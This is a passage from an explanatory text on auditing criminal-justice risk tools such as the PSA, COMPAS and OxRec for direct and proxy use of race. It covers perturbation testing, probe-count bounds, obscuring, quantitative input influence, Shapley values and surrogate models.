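Complete enumeration is the only query test that can prove a model does not use an input directly, because it leaves no case untried. It also finds interactions, where one input matters only in combination with another. The PSA's violence flag, which warns of a new violent arrest, contains one. *PSA Scoring Grids*, from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, lists 2 points for a current violent offence and a third if the person is also 20 or younger. Age makes no difference to the flag if the current offence is not violent.

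The other points for the flag come from a pending charge (1 point), any prior conviction (1 point) and prior violent convictions (1 point for one or two, 2 points for three or more). The tool raises the flag at 4 points. Leaving age aside, there are sixteen possible combinations of answers, excluding those with a prior violent conviction but no prior conviction. Changing the age from 21 to 20 adds a point in eight of the sixteen, but raises the flag in only the two where the person had exactly 3 points before the change.

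### What random probes can miss

For larger tools, the auditor has to test a sample of cases and can miss a rare interaction between inputs. Suppose a tool adds 20 points for members of group B who are under 21 and unemployed, and otherwise ignores group. If 1 percent of people in each group are under 21 and unemployed, changing the group alters the score by 20 points in 1 percent of cases, and the mean change is only 0.2 points.

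Each random probe has a 99 percent chance of missing the rule. The chance that a hundred independent probes all miss it is

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so an auditor who stops there would wrongly see a clean tool more than a third of the time. With three hundred probes the chance falls to about 5 percent.

The same reasoning can run backwards, from a clean result to the largest share it leaves open. Let *p* be the true share of cases in which changing the attribute changes the score. The chance of seeing no change in *n* probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

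> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. An auditor who wants 99 percent confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6.

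| Random probes, none showing a change | Chance of missing a rule that affects 1% of cases | Chance of missing a rule that affects 0.1% of cases | 95% upper bound on the share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 0.1% |

Even a bound of 1 percent would allow a rule that affects 435 of the roughly 43,500 OxRec assessments made each year. The bound also doesn't measure how large the effect is, and it holds only for the population from which the auditor drew the cases. Three hundred clean probes on prisoners, for example, would not rule out direct use of the input among people on bail.

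Themis handles this situation badly. It keeps sampling until its margin of error is small enough, and it calculates the margin as

> margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/r)

where *p* is the share of changes so far, *r* the number of samples and *z* a constant set by the confidence level. If no case has changed, *p* is zero and so is the margin. Themis then stops as soon as it has passed its minimum number of samples, and it returns a share of zero with no apparent uncertainty. With a minimum of a hundred realistic cases, it would miss the rule about young unemployed people 37 percent of the time. Medical statisticians know the problem: *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the commonly used approximations do not work when a study has seen no adverse events.

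An auditor can also find rare rules faster by testing unrealistic cases as well as realistic ones. If a form has five age bands, one of them for people under 21, and a yes-or-no question about employment, then drawing each answer at random makes one case in ten young and unemployed. A hundred such cases have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all missing the rule. All-pairs testing, an older technique that Galhotra and colleagues suggest combining with theirs, builds a set of cases in which every pair of answers occurs at least once. At least one case must therefore be under 21 and unemployed, and changing the group in that case exposes the rule. All-pairs testing could still miss a rule that also required a prior conviction.

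Made-up cases of this kind are good for finding a rule, but the auditor needs realistic cases to learn how many people the rule affects, so a thorough audit uses both. The auditor can rehearse the plan on the PSA, where the extra point for young people with a violent offence is public, and count how many probes it takes to find that rule.

### When the auditor sees only a category

Reporting scores in categories, such as COMPAS deciles, hides small changes. The PSA converts every total from 9 to 13 points to a 6 on its scale for new arrests, so an attribute could add four points without changing the reported score.

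The test takes many more queries when the tool reports only risk bands instead of percentages. Suppose a tool adds 3 percentage points for everyone in group B, its bands change at 30 and 50 percent, and its predictions spread evenly from 10 to 70 percent. An auditor who sees the percentages will find the rule with a single pair of queries. One who sees only the bands will notice it only in the 10 percent of cases that lie within 3 points below a boundary, and needs 29 random pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the rule applied to only 1 percent of people, the band would change in about 0.1 percent of cases, and the auditor would need about 3,000 pairs.

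An auditor with query access can get around this by taking a case and raising some other input, such as the number of prior arrests, one step at a time until the band changes. They then go back one step, so that the case lies just below the boundary, and change the protected attribute. Using smaller steps lets the auditor detect smaller effects.

### Query costs measured in 2026

Three papers from 2026 study how many queries an audit needs, but they all estimate gaps between groups. None tests whether changing the attribute changes an individual's score.

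Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, audited neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their auditor submits real records one at a time. After each record, the auditor updates a statistical test of whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differ by more than 5 percentage points. The audit stops when the evidence is strong enough either way, or after 4,000 queries.

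They compared access to the yes-or-no decision, the score between 0 and 1, and the logit, which is the unbounded number the network converts into the score. In a risk assessment tool, these correspond roughly to the risk band, the percentage and the total before conversion. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one of their networks.

| Data | True gap | Decision only | Score | Logit |
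|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult (US census) | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The audit needed few queries when the gap was far above the 5-point tolerance and many when it was closer. On the survey data, a quarter of the runs that used only decisions ended without a verdict. Audits that used scores or logits needed fewer queries, perhaps partly because they compared average scores or average logits, each with its own tolerance, rather than the rates of positive decisions.

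Seeing scores or logits instead of only decisions no longer helped consistently in a harder test, equal opportunity, which compares only people who earned more than $50,000. The network trained on the Adult data had a gap of 7.5 points on this test, but 16 of the 20 decision-only runs were inconclusive.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose queries so that an audit needs fewer of them. The method trains two models to imitate the black box. Both fit the answers collected so far, but one has the largest possible gap between groups and the other has the smallest. The method then queries the cases where the two models' outputs differ most. The gap is the difference between groups in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For a hate speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased,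 the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling within each group needed 5,956. For a commercial language model that guessed people's professions from their biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) proved limits on how many queries it takes to estimate the largest difference in average outcome between any two of several groups. They also considered a model owner who alters some answers to hide a gap. An owner could do the same in a perturbation test, because two cases that differ only in race are easy to recognise. An auditor who does not trust the vendor should submit many other cases between the two versions.

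These query counts do not apply to a test of direct use, because a gap between groups does not prove that a tool uses the attribute. A tool can also use the attribute and show almost no gap, as did the decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested. They proved that if every combination of the other answers occurs equally often in both groups, the gap cannot exceed the share of cases whose output changes when only the attribute is changed. A gap would then prove direct use, but real populations do not meet that condition.

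A perturbation test can require far less data than any of these audits, or far more. If a tool adds points for everyone in one group, a single pair of queries shows it, because the two queries differ only in group membership. Detecting a rule that applies to one person in a thousand takes about 3,000 pairs.

### Impossible people

Changing one field can produce a record that no real person could have. If the auditor changes a defendant's age from 45 to 20 but leaves the age at first arrest at 30, the record contradicts itself, and the software may reject it or return a meaningless score. Of the PSA's 1,728 input combinations, 360 describe someone who has no convictions but has a violent conviction or a past sentence. If changing a field changes the score only in such cases, that is not evidence that the tool uses the field directly, because the definition of direct use refers to possible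 cases. The auditor should list the impossible combinations before starting and exclude them.

Many other altered cases are possible but rare. As Galhotra and colleagues note, education is correlated with age, so changing one without the other can produce records that rarely occur in practice. Such a case still counts as proof of direct use of the changed input, because the software would treat a real person with those answers the same way. But it should not count towards the share of people affected.

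A related objection is that race can't be changed in isolation, since a person of another race might also have had a different job, neighbourhood and arrest record. The perturbation test therefore shows only whether the software treats two otherwise identical records differently because of one field, not what score the person would have received had they been of another race.

### Tools with no race field

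A tool that does not ask about race passes the test trivially, because there is no race field to change. According to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the PSA does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography. An auditor could confirm that race is not among the nine factors, but prior convictions and missed court dates may still correlate with race. The auditor should also check that the software does not fetch race from a linked court or prison record. Tests with invented cases would not reveal this, because those cases have no linked records.

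The Dutch version of OxRec also passes this test trivially for migration background. An auditor could change the neighbourhood score instead, but that measures only the score's influence on the model's output, which is one half of proxy use. To measure the other half, the score's association with migration background, the auditor needs data on real people and must account for correlations among neighbourhood, income and the other inputs.

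## Removing the information that proxies carry

A tool with no race field can still respond to race through prior arrests, neighbourhood or employment. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, examined six facts about defendants in the Broward County data: age, sex, adult priors and three counts of juvenile charges. All six were associated with race. When they used these facts to predict re-arrest without including race, the predictions still differed sharply between racial groups.

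To measure this, two methods published in 2016 alter the other inputs.

### The obscuring method

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, reason that inputs carry information about race to the extent that someone could use them to predict race. Their method, called obscuring, alters the inputs just enough to make that prediction fail. The auditor needs query access and a set of real cases that record each person's race and whether they reoffended. The procedure has four steps:

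1. Measure how well the other inputs predict the attribute.
2. Alter those inputs until they predict it no better than guessing.
3. Submit the altered cases to the black box.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two sets of scores.

> indirect influence = accuracy on the original cases − accuracy on the altered cases

Step 1 uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in each group. Suppose 90 percent of the cases belong to group A. Someone who always guesses A is wrong only 10 percent of the time, but their balanced error rate is 50 percent, because they are wrong about everyone in group B. With two groups, a balanced error rate of 50 percent means that the inputs contain no information about which group a case belongs to.

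For step 2, suppose three people in group A have 0, 1 and 2 prior arrests, and three in group B have 2, 3 and 7. The auditor ranks people within each group and averages the two groups' values at each rank.

| Rank within the group | Group A | Group B | New value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

The best method of guessing a person's group from the original numbers would make mistakes only among people with 2 arrests, for a balanced error rate of 17 percent. The rate rises to 50 percent with the new numbers. Within each group, people stay in the same order by number of arrests. With more than two groups, the auditor takes the median at each rank.

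Categories such as type of housing have no ranks, so the method reassigns as few people as possible between categories until every group has the same mix. If the tool also has a race field, the auditor removes that information too, so the result can't separate the tool's direct use of race from its use of race through proxies.

### What the experiments found

Adler and colleagues tested obscuring on five datasets: artificial data, American census records, German credit applications, chemistry experiments, and the records of 38,624 prisoners released in fifteen American states in 1994. They trained a decision tree, a neural network and a support vector machine on each dataset.

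In the artificial data, input B was always twice input A, and input C was the negative of A. The decision tree used only A, and an existing test for direct influence correctly found that B and C had none. Obscuring any one of the three inputs cut the tree's accuracy from 100 percent to between 50 and 53 percent, because the value of each determines the other two.

All three models predicted whether the prisoners would be re-arrested within three years. The most influential inputs in all three were the number of prior arrests, age at release and time served. Sex, drug abuse, alcohol abuse and misconduct in prison mattered least.

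The two kinds of test gave different results on the census records. In the decision tree that predicted income, the direct test found no effect of sex or race on the predictions, but obscuring sex changed 13 percent of them and obscuring race changed 8 percent.

Some of that 8 percent may be noise. In the artificial data, obscuring a random number changed 3 to 4 percent of predictions, and the procedure for obscuring categories assigns some people to a category at random. An auditor can check by inventing a meaningless attribute, such as a coin flip for each person, and obscuring it too. If obscuring the coin flip changes nearly as many scores as obscuring race does, the result for race means little.

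### Quantitative input influence

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) replace an input with random draws from the population. In their example, a moving company's software uses applicants' sex and their ability to lift heavy weights, and approves 20 percent of the women. If the analyst randomly replaces every woman's recorded sex, the approval rate doesn't change, but it rises if the analyst replaces lifting ability instead. The software was therefore relying on lifting ability and not on sex, even though the two are correlated.

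The auditor picks a quantity of interest *Q*, and the influence of input *i* is

> influence of i = Q(real cases) − Q(cases with i replaced at random)

*Q*, the quantity the auditor measures, can be one person's result, the share of a group that the tool flags, or the gap between two groups. The gap is the most useful choice for finding proxies. If it shrinks when the auditor replaces each person's neighbourhood with a random one, neighbourhood was contributing to the gap.

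Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier on a survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984 to predict whether someone has ever been arrested. When they replaced drug history with randomly chosen values, the racial gap in predictions grew, even though drug history was correlated with race. Deleting an input merely because it correlates with race can therefore make a disparity worse.

Unlike obscuring, quantitative input influence always gives an attribute zero influence if the tool doesn't take it as an input. In one of the arrest classifiers, removing sex as an input reduced its measured influence from 0.135 to zero, but the correlation between sex and the predictions only fell from 0.265 to 0.253. An auditor would use obscuring to estimate how much a tool depends on racial information overall, and quantitative input influence to find which inputs produce the gap.

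### Sharing the influence among inputs

Replacing one input at a time often has no effect. Datta, Sen and Zick examined 19,537 people in the census data and found that for more than half of them no single input had any influence on the prediction. They therefore also replace sets of inputs together, and must then decide how to divide the joint effect among the inputs.

Suppose a tool flags people who have three or more prior arrests and no job. In the population, 30 percent have that many arrests, 40 percent have no job, and 20 percent have both. Replacing a flagged person's arrest count with that of a random person clears them with probability 0.7. Replacing only their employment status clears them with probability 0.6, and replacing both with the values of one random person clears them with probability 0.8. The separate effects add up to 1.3, more than the joint effect, because either change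 alone can clear the person.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a joint venture, resolves this. The auditor replaces the inputs one after another, credits each with the change it adds, and averages over every possible order:

> Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(i and the inputs before it) − v(the inputs before it)]

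Here *v* is the probability that the result changes when the auditor replaces those inputs.

| | Arrests replaced first | Employment replaced first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to arrests | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Credit to employment | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

For someone with few arrests and a job, replacing either input alone never gets them flagged, but replacing both does with probability 0.2. Each input has a Shapley value of 0.1, whereas testing the inputs one at a time would give zero for both.

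The Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that meets three conditions: inputs with the same effect get the same credit, the credits add up to the joint effect, and an input gets more credit if it contributes more to every set. OxRec's thirteen inputs can be ordered in over six billion ways, so auditors average over a random sample of orders instead of computing the value exactly. SHAP, a widely used program for explaining models, uses the same rule.

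In the arrest data, Datta, Sen and Zick examined a Black man born in 1984 whom the classifier had labelled as likely to have been arrested, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. Race, year of birth and sex accounted for most of the weight in his Shapley values. Race was an input to this classifier, so the classifier used it directly.

These numbers depend on where the replacements come from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that an influence figure is meaningful only once the analyst has specified how they change the inputs. In the example above, if the auditor drew replacements from a population in which nobody had a job, employment would get no credit.

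### Combinations that still reveal the attribute

Obscuring treats each input separately, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave some influence behind. Suppose everyone in group A has either both a stable job and a stable address or neither, while everyone in group B has exactly one of the two. If half of each group has a stable job and half has a stable address, each input has the same distribution in both groups, so the method leaves both inputs unchanged even though together they identify everyone's group.

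Johndrow and Lum solve this by adjusting the inputs one at a time. They adjust the first input for race, the second for race and the adjusted first input, the third for race and both adjusted inputs, and so on. In the example, the adjusted address becomes a coin flip unrelated to the job, so the pair no longer reveals the group.

They compared the approaches on 10,000 simulated cases. One group still had far more very high predictions than the other after separate adjustments, but the two distributions were nearly the same after chained adjustments. They then applied the chained adjustments to the six inputs from Broward County and trained new models to predict re-arrest. The predictions hardly differed by race, and accuracy fell only slightly. Nobody could submit the adjusted cases to COMPAS, so this was not an audit of that tool. The result also depends on how well each regression in the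 chain describes the data.

*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the research group behind the obscuring method, handles all inputs at once with three neural networks. The first compresses a person's inputs into a short code. The second tries to recover the protected attribute from the code, and training continues until it no longer can. The third rebuilds the inputs from the code and the attribute. The auditor can then change the attribute, rebuild the person's other inputs to match and submit the new case to the scoring model. This gives an influence figure for each person.

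Marx and colleagues also test how reliable the audit is by measuring how accurately the third network rebuilds the inputs and how much the code still reveals. These checks matter because the networks can fail. In a test on pictures of simple shapes, the audited model predicted whether the shape was a heart, so shape should have had a large influence. The audit ranked shape first but gave it only a small influence. The third network rebuilt most pictures fairly accurately, but the model was sensitive to the remaining errors, which may explain the low figure. On the census data, the new method found more varied influences than obscuring did, which Marx and colleagues count in its favour. But the true influences in those data are unknown, so the variation alone doesn't show that the new figures are better.

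### Cases the tool was never built for

Like changes to a single field, obscuring and random replacement can produce impossible people, such as someone with 4.5 prior arrests. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of retired children in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. A complex model was not trained on such people, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, and the auditor would mistake this for the influence of the removed information.

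The objection applies mainly to complex models. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that in an ordinary linear regression, the expected importance of a shuffled input depends only on its weight and how much it varies. Unlikely combinations of inputs therefore do little harm in a weighted sum such as OxRec's.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to keep altered cases realistic. The first converts each input to a bell curve, predicts one input from the others, and shuffles only the part the prediction misses. The second generates artificial copies of the inputs that preserve the correlations among them. The third moves each input only a short distance at a time. They prove that the first two methods reproduce the original pattern of the data if the correlations have a form called a Gaussian copula. This assumption suits inputs such as age better than yes-or-no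 answers.

Shuffling only the part of an input that the other inputs don't predict keeps cases realistic, but it measures only what that input adds to the others, so it can miss proxies. If neighbourhood and income carry the same information about race, each may appear unimportant because the other still supplies it. An auditor looking for proxies should therefore replace such inputs together as well as separately.

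### Why accuracy is the wrong measure of treatment

Suppose a tool flags anyone with three or more arrests. Among the six people in the table of arrests, it flags nobody in group A and two people in group B on the original cases. On the altered cases, it flags the highest-ranked person in each group, so it now flags the person in group A with 2 arrests and no longer flags the person in group B with 3.

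Suppose a tool classifies six people by whether they will reoffend, and removing a feature's information swaps its predictions for two of them. If both go on to reoffend, the tool was wrong about one before the change and is wrong about the other after it, so its accuracy is unchanged. The feature's influence, measured by the change in accuracy, is therefore zero, although a third of the predictions changed.

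Adler and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this. The auditor compares the tool's scores for the altered cases with its scores for the original cases, rather than with what people later did. This measure, called consistency, starts at 100 percent and falls to 67 percent in the example. An auditor can use it without knowing who reoffended. On the German credit data, where accuracy had put the inputs in an almost arbitrary order, consistency gave a fairly similar ranking for all three models.

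Consistency doesn't show who gained or lost, so the auditor should also count the flags in each group. In the example, the count rises from 0 to 1 in one group and falls from 2 to 1 in the other.

Accuracy has another weakness in criminal justice, where it usually means agreement with later arrests. Johndrow and Lum cite research finding that Black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black users several times as often. When arrests depend partly on race, information about race helps predict them, so removing it can lower measured accuracy without making the tool worse at predicting crime.

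### Proxy or legitimate predictor

Prior arrests carry information about race, but they also help predict re-arrest among people of the same race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty, since facts relevant to a decision are sometimes also reliable signs of group membership, and withholding them reduces accuracy.

Under one definition, data can show whether an input is a proxy. According to Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), the US Federal Reserve counts an input as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. By that standard, prior arrests are not a proxy for race if they still predict re-arrest within each racial group. Obscuring the inputs offers a way to check this because it preserves the ranking within each group. If a model stays accurate on obscured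 inputs, as Johndrow and Lum's models did, most of what it learns from those inputs has little to do with race.

The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. Changing 3 arrests to 2 for someone in group B corrects the record if heavier policing caused the difference, but discards a relevant fact if behaviour caused it. The auditor can't tell which from arrest data. Johndrow and Lum argue that without good evidence of a real difference, one should assume there is none. That assumption is a defensible starting point for a court that worries about biased policing, but an audit built on it can't also serve as evidence for it. Datta, Sen and Zick likewise treat whether a proxy is discriminatory as a moral judgement that depends on the task.

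*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) finds that American law has no clear test for variables that stand in for race, and proposes that lawmakers gradually develop caps on a tool's proxy power.

Any such cap needs a measure of how much an input reveals about group membership, but measures that average over everyone, such as correlation, can miss a strong proxy. In Sharma's artificial data, 1 percent of people gave a certain answer and 92 percent of them belonged to one group, but the correlation between answer and group was only 0.19. Sharma's test therefore flags an input if members of a group are at least *B* times as likely as everyone else to give some particular answer or to fall within some range of values.

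In the earlier example, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other live in poor neighbourhoods, the ratio is 4. Sharma uses *B* = 3 in one illustration and *B* = 19 in another, so neighbourhood would be a proxy under the first threshold but not the second. The test needs only records of people's answers and groups, so an outsider could run it on the Broward County data, but it measures only association, not influence.

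Sharma also trains a second model to correct a proxy using the person's other answers, which makers can use instead of deleting the proxy. This model needs data on people's groups during training, but not when the tool scores someone new. Obscuring is unsuitable for live scoring because changing 3 arrests to 2 requires knowing the defendant's group, so the tool would be using race directly.

In Californian census data, low education was a sign of belonging to the category "some other race". Deleting education from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Correcting education with a neural network instead preserved 51 to 89 percent of its contribution, depending on the strength of the correction. The test and the correction both handle one input at a time, so a combination of inputs can still reveal the group. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the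 research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

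## Imitating the tool with a readable model

Changing or obscuring an input only works if the auditor can submit the altered cases to the tool, which the public cannot do with COMPAS. An auditor who has only records can instead train a readable model to predict the recorded scores, then study that model. The readable model is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the tool's scores.

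*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) adapts the idea from distillation, in which a small, fast machine-learning model learns to copy the outputs of a large one. It adds a second model, trained on the same people to predict what they went on to do. Differences between the two models point to places where the tool's scores depart from the outcomes.

### Two models from the same records

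For each person, the auditor needs the tool's score, whether the person reoffended, and at least some of the facts that the tool may have used. The surrogate learns by making its average squared error as small as possible:

> surrogate loss = (1/T) × Σ (S − Ŝ)²

Here *T* is the number of people, *S* the tool's score and *Ŝ* the surrogate's prediction of it. The outcome model predicts *O*, which is 1 for someone who reoffended and 0 for everyone else. If *p* is the probability it gives, its loss is

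> outcome loss = −(1/T) × Σ [O × ln(p) + (1 − O) × ln(1 − p)]

A person with a predicted 80 percent probability of reoffending adds 0.22 to the sum if they do and 1.61 if they don't, so confident mistakes add the most.

Both models have the same additive form:

> prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The surrogate predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts the log-odds of reoffending, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each curve hᵢ gives the amount input *i* adds to the prediction at each of its values. Tan and colleagues build the curves from many small decision trees, so they can bend, whereas in a linear regression they would have to be straight lines. The optional terms hᵢⱼ capture interactions between two inputs. In data from the lender Lending Club, for example, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis,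 than for later ones.

Because each model is a sum of curves, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's:

> difference for input i = hᵢ in the surrogate − hᵢ in the outcome model

A positive difference at some value means the surrogate assigns more risk to people with that value than the outcomes warrant. An auditor could not do this subtraction with two neural networks, because they have no matching parts.

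To separate real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues refitted both models on many random splits of the records and measured how much the curves varied:

> 95% interval = average difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2 × Cov(s, o))

where *s* and *o* are the values of the two curves. The covariance matters because both models learn from the same people, so a quirk of the sample can push both curves the same way. Each interval applies to a single value of the input. An auditor who checks 60 separate ages should expect about three 95 percent intervals to exclude zero by chance, even if the true curves are identical. Tan and colleagues reduce this risk by using a variance estimate that tends to be too large.

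### Why scores may need recalibrating

The comparison works only if a step up in the score corresponds to the same increase in risk everywhere on the scale. The Chicago police had a score from 0 to 500 for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The actual rate of involvement barely rose with the score up to about 350, then climbed sharply. An input that moved people from 100 to 300 would appear to have a large effect in the surrogate and almost none in the outcome model.

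Tan and colleagues fix this by learning a curve that converts the scores so that equal steps in the converted score match equal steps in the log-odds of the outcome. They then train the surrogate on the converted scores. The Chicago and Lending Club scores needed this conversion, but the COMPAS scores already rose linearly with the log-odds.

A scale can be nonlinear because the audited population differs from the one the maker used, or because the maker stretched the part of the scale where distinctions matter most. The conversion assumes that the tool was originally well calibrated, so if the Chicago score was bad at ranking people below 350, the conversion would hide some of that fault.

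### Tests on tools with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a score whose formula they knew. Other researchers had proposed it for estimating whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon:

> score = 3 × suspicious object + 1 × sight of criminal activity + 1 × bulge in clothing

They computed this score for 126,457 stops from 2012 and gave the surrogate 40 recorded facts about each stop. It recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other facts a weight of zero. This was an easy test, since the formula was a simple weighted sum and the records contained every fact it used.

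The Chicago score was a harder test because its formula was unknown. The police had released 16 facts about each person and said the score used eight of them. The surrogate, fitted to all 16, gave weight to only those eight. The unused facts, which included race and sex, were given weight in the outcome model, so they contained information the score could have used.

In both tests the auditor had every input the tool used, as far as anyone knows. With COMPAS, most of the questionnaire answers are missing.

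### What the COMPAS surrogate found

Tan and colleagues fitted the surrogate to the COMPAS deciles in the Broward County data and the outcome model to later reoffending.

| Input | Surrogate compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of priors | Nearly the same over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Nearly the same |
| Age 18 and 19 | Low risk in the surrogate, highest risk in the outcome model |
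| Age over 70 | Different, with intervals that don't overlap |
| Race | Higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants than the outcomes warrant |
| Sex | Higher risk for women and lower risk for men than the outcomes warrant |

The results for the youngest and oldest defendants are based on few people, because only 3 percent of the sample were between 18 and 20 and 0.5 percent were over 70. The low scores at 18 and 19 are odd, because the published formula raises the score of younger people. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may not model interactions well. In the outcome data, being very young interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. Teenagers may also score low because they have had less time to build up the history of drug use and failed supervision that the questionnaire asks about. Those answers are missing from the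 data.

Tan and colleagues describe the effect of sex in the two models as opposite. This may come from COMPAS's sex-specific norm groups, which would shift the deciles in the observed direction if men have higher raw scores. A formula that ignored sex would give a flat curve, so ranking men and women separately fits the result better, though missing answers could also produce it. An auditor could check by fitting the surrogate to the raw scores instead of the deciles.

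For race, Tan and colleagues warn that historical discrimination may have biased the outcomes. If so, the outcome model already overstates Black defendants' risk, and the surrogate's curve is even higher. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, distinguish explanations that reveal bias a system produces from those that reveal wider inequalities in society. The outcome model's race curve is mainly evidence about policing and society. The gap between the two curves is evidence about the tool, but it may arise because the tool uses an answer the auditor has never seen.

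### How faithful the surrogates were

Tan and colleagues measured fidelity by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between the surrogate's score and the tool's. They also tried linear models and random forests. A random forest averages many decision trees and is flexible but hard to read.

| Tool and scale | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
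|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An error of 2 deciles is large enough to turn a 4, which is low risk, into a 6, which is medium. If all ten deciles were equally common, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 2.9, so the surrogate would account for only about half of the variance. Rounding to whole deciles would explain an error of just 0.3.

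Missing inputs are the most likely explanation for the surrogate's error. The surrogate's shape is probably not the cause, because the random forest did no better. A shortage of data is also unlikely to be the cause. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the error fell only from 2.00 to 1.98, and when they cut the training set to 1,000 people, it rose only to 2.1.

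A single fidelity figure can also hide a difference between groups. If the error were 1.5 for one group and 2.4 for another of the same size, the overall figure would still be 2.0, but the surrogate would predict the second group's scores less accurately. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recommends telling users about such gaps.

### A test for missing inputs

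Tan and colleagues devised a test that compares the surrogate's errors with the outcome model's. Suppose a tool uses employment, which also helps predict reoffending, but the auditor has no employment data. The surrogate will be wrong about some people's scores, and the outcome model will tend to be wrong about the same people, so their errors should be positively correlated. If the data contain every important input, the errors should be unrelated.

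The table gives 95 percent intervals for three measures of correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the errors follow a straight line, and the other two use only the errors' ranks.

| Tool | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
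| Chicago police | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Only the COMPAS correlation is clearly above zero. At 0.1 it is small, but whether a particular person reoffends depends heavily on chance, so most of the outcome model's error is noise even when an important input is missing. The result also fits the known gaps in the Broward County data, which contain no answers about drugs, work or schooling.

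The test can't detect inputs that affect the score but don't predict the outcome. If a tool added points for an irrelevant fact, only the surrogate would make errors as a result, and the correlation would stay near zero. The test can also give a false positive if both models miss the same interaction. This is unlikely for COMPAS, because a random forest, which can capture interactions, fitted the scores no better than the surrogate did.

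### What a flat or steep race curve proves

Tan and colleagues include race as an input to the surrogate even when the tool may not use it. They argue that a flat race curve is evidence about both whether the tool used race and whether it is biased without using it. The first claim holds under certain conditions, but the second is too strong.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish two statements. The first is that a function ignores an input, so changing the input never changes the result. The second is that the input adds no information once all the others are known. A perturbation test examines the first, and a surrogate's race curve is closer to the second. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if, among other conditions, the measured inputs fully determine the result and the other inputs don't already determine the one in question. Their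 proof covers continuous inputs. For race, the same reasoning requires people of each race with every combination of the other answers.

| | Data contain every input the tool uses | Some inputs are missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat race curve** | No direct use, if the surrogate captures all interactions; proxy use is still possible | Direct use is possible if a missing input cancels it out |
| **Steep race curve** | Direct use, if the other curves have the right shape | Direct use, or a missing input that differs by race |

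The Chicago result belongs in the top left cell. It supports the police's statement that the score doesn't use race, but it can't rule out that the score uses a proxy for race. If a tool relies on neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, and the surrogate is given both, the neighbourhood curve will be steep and the race curve flat.

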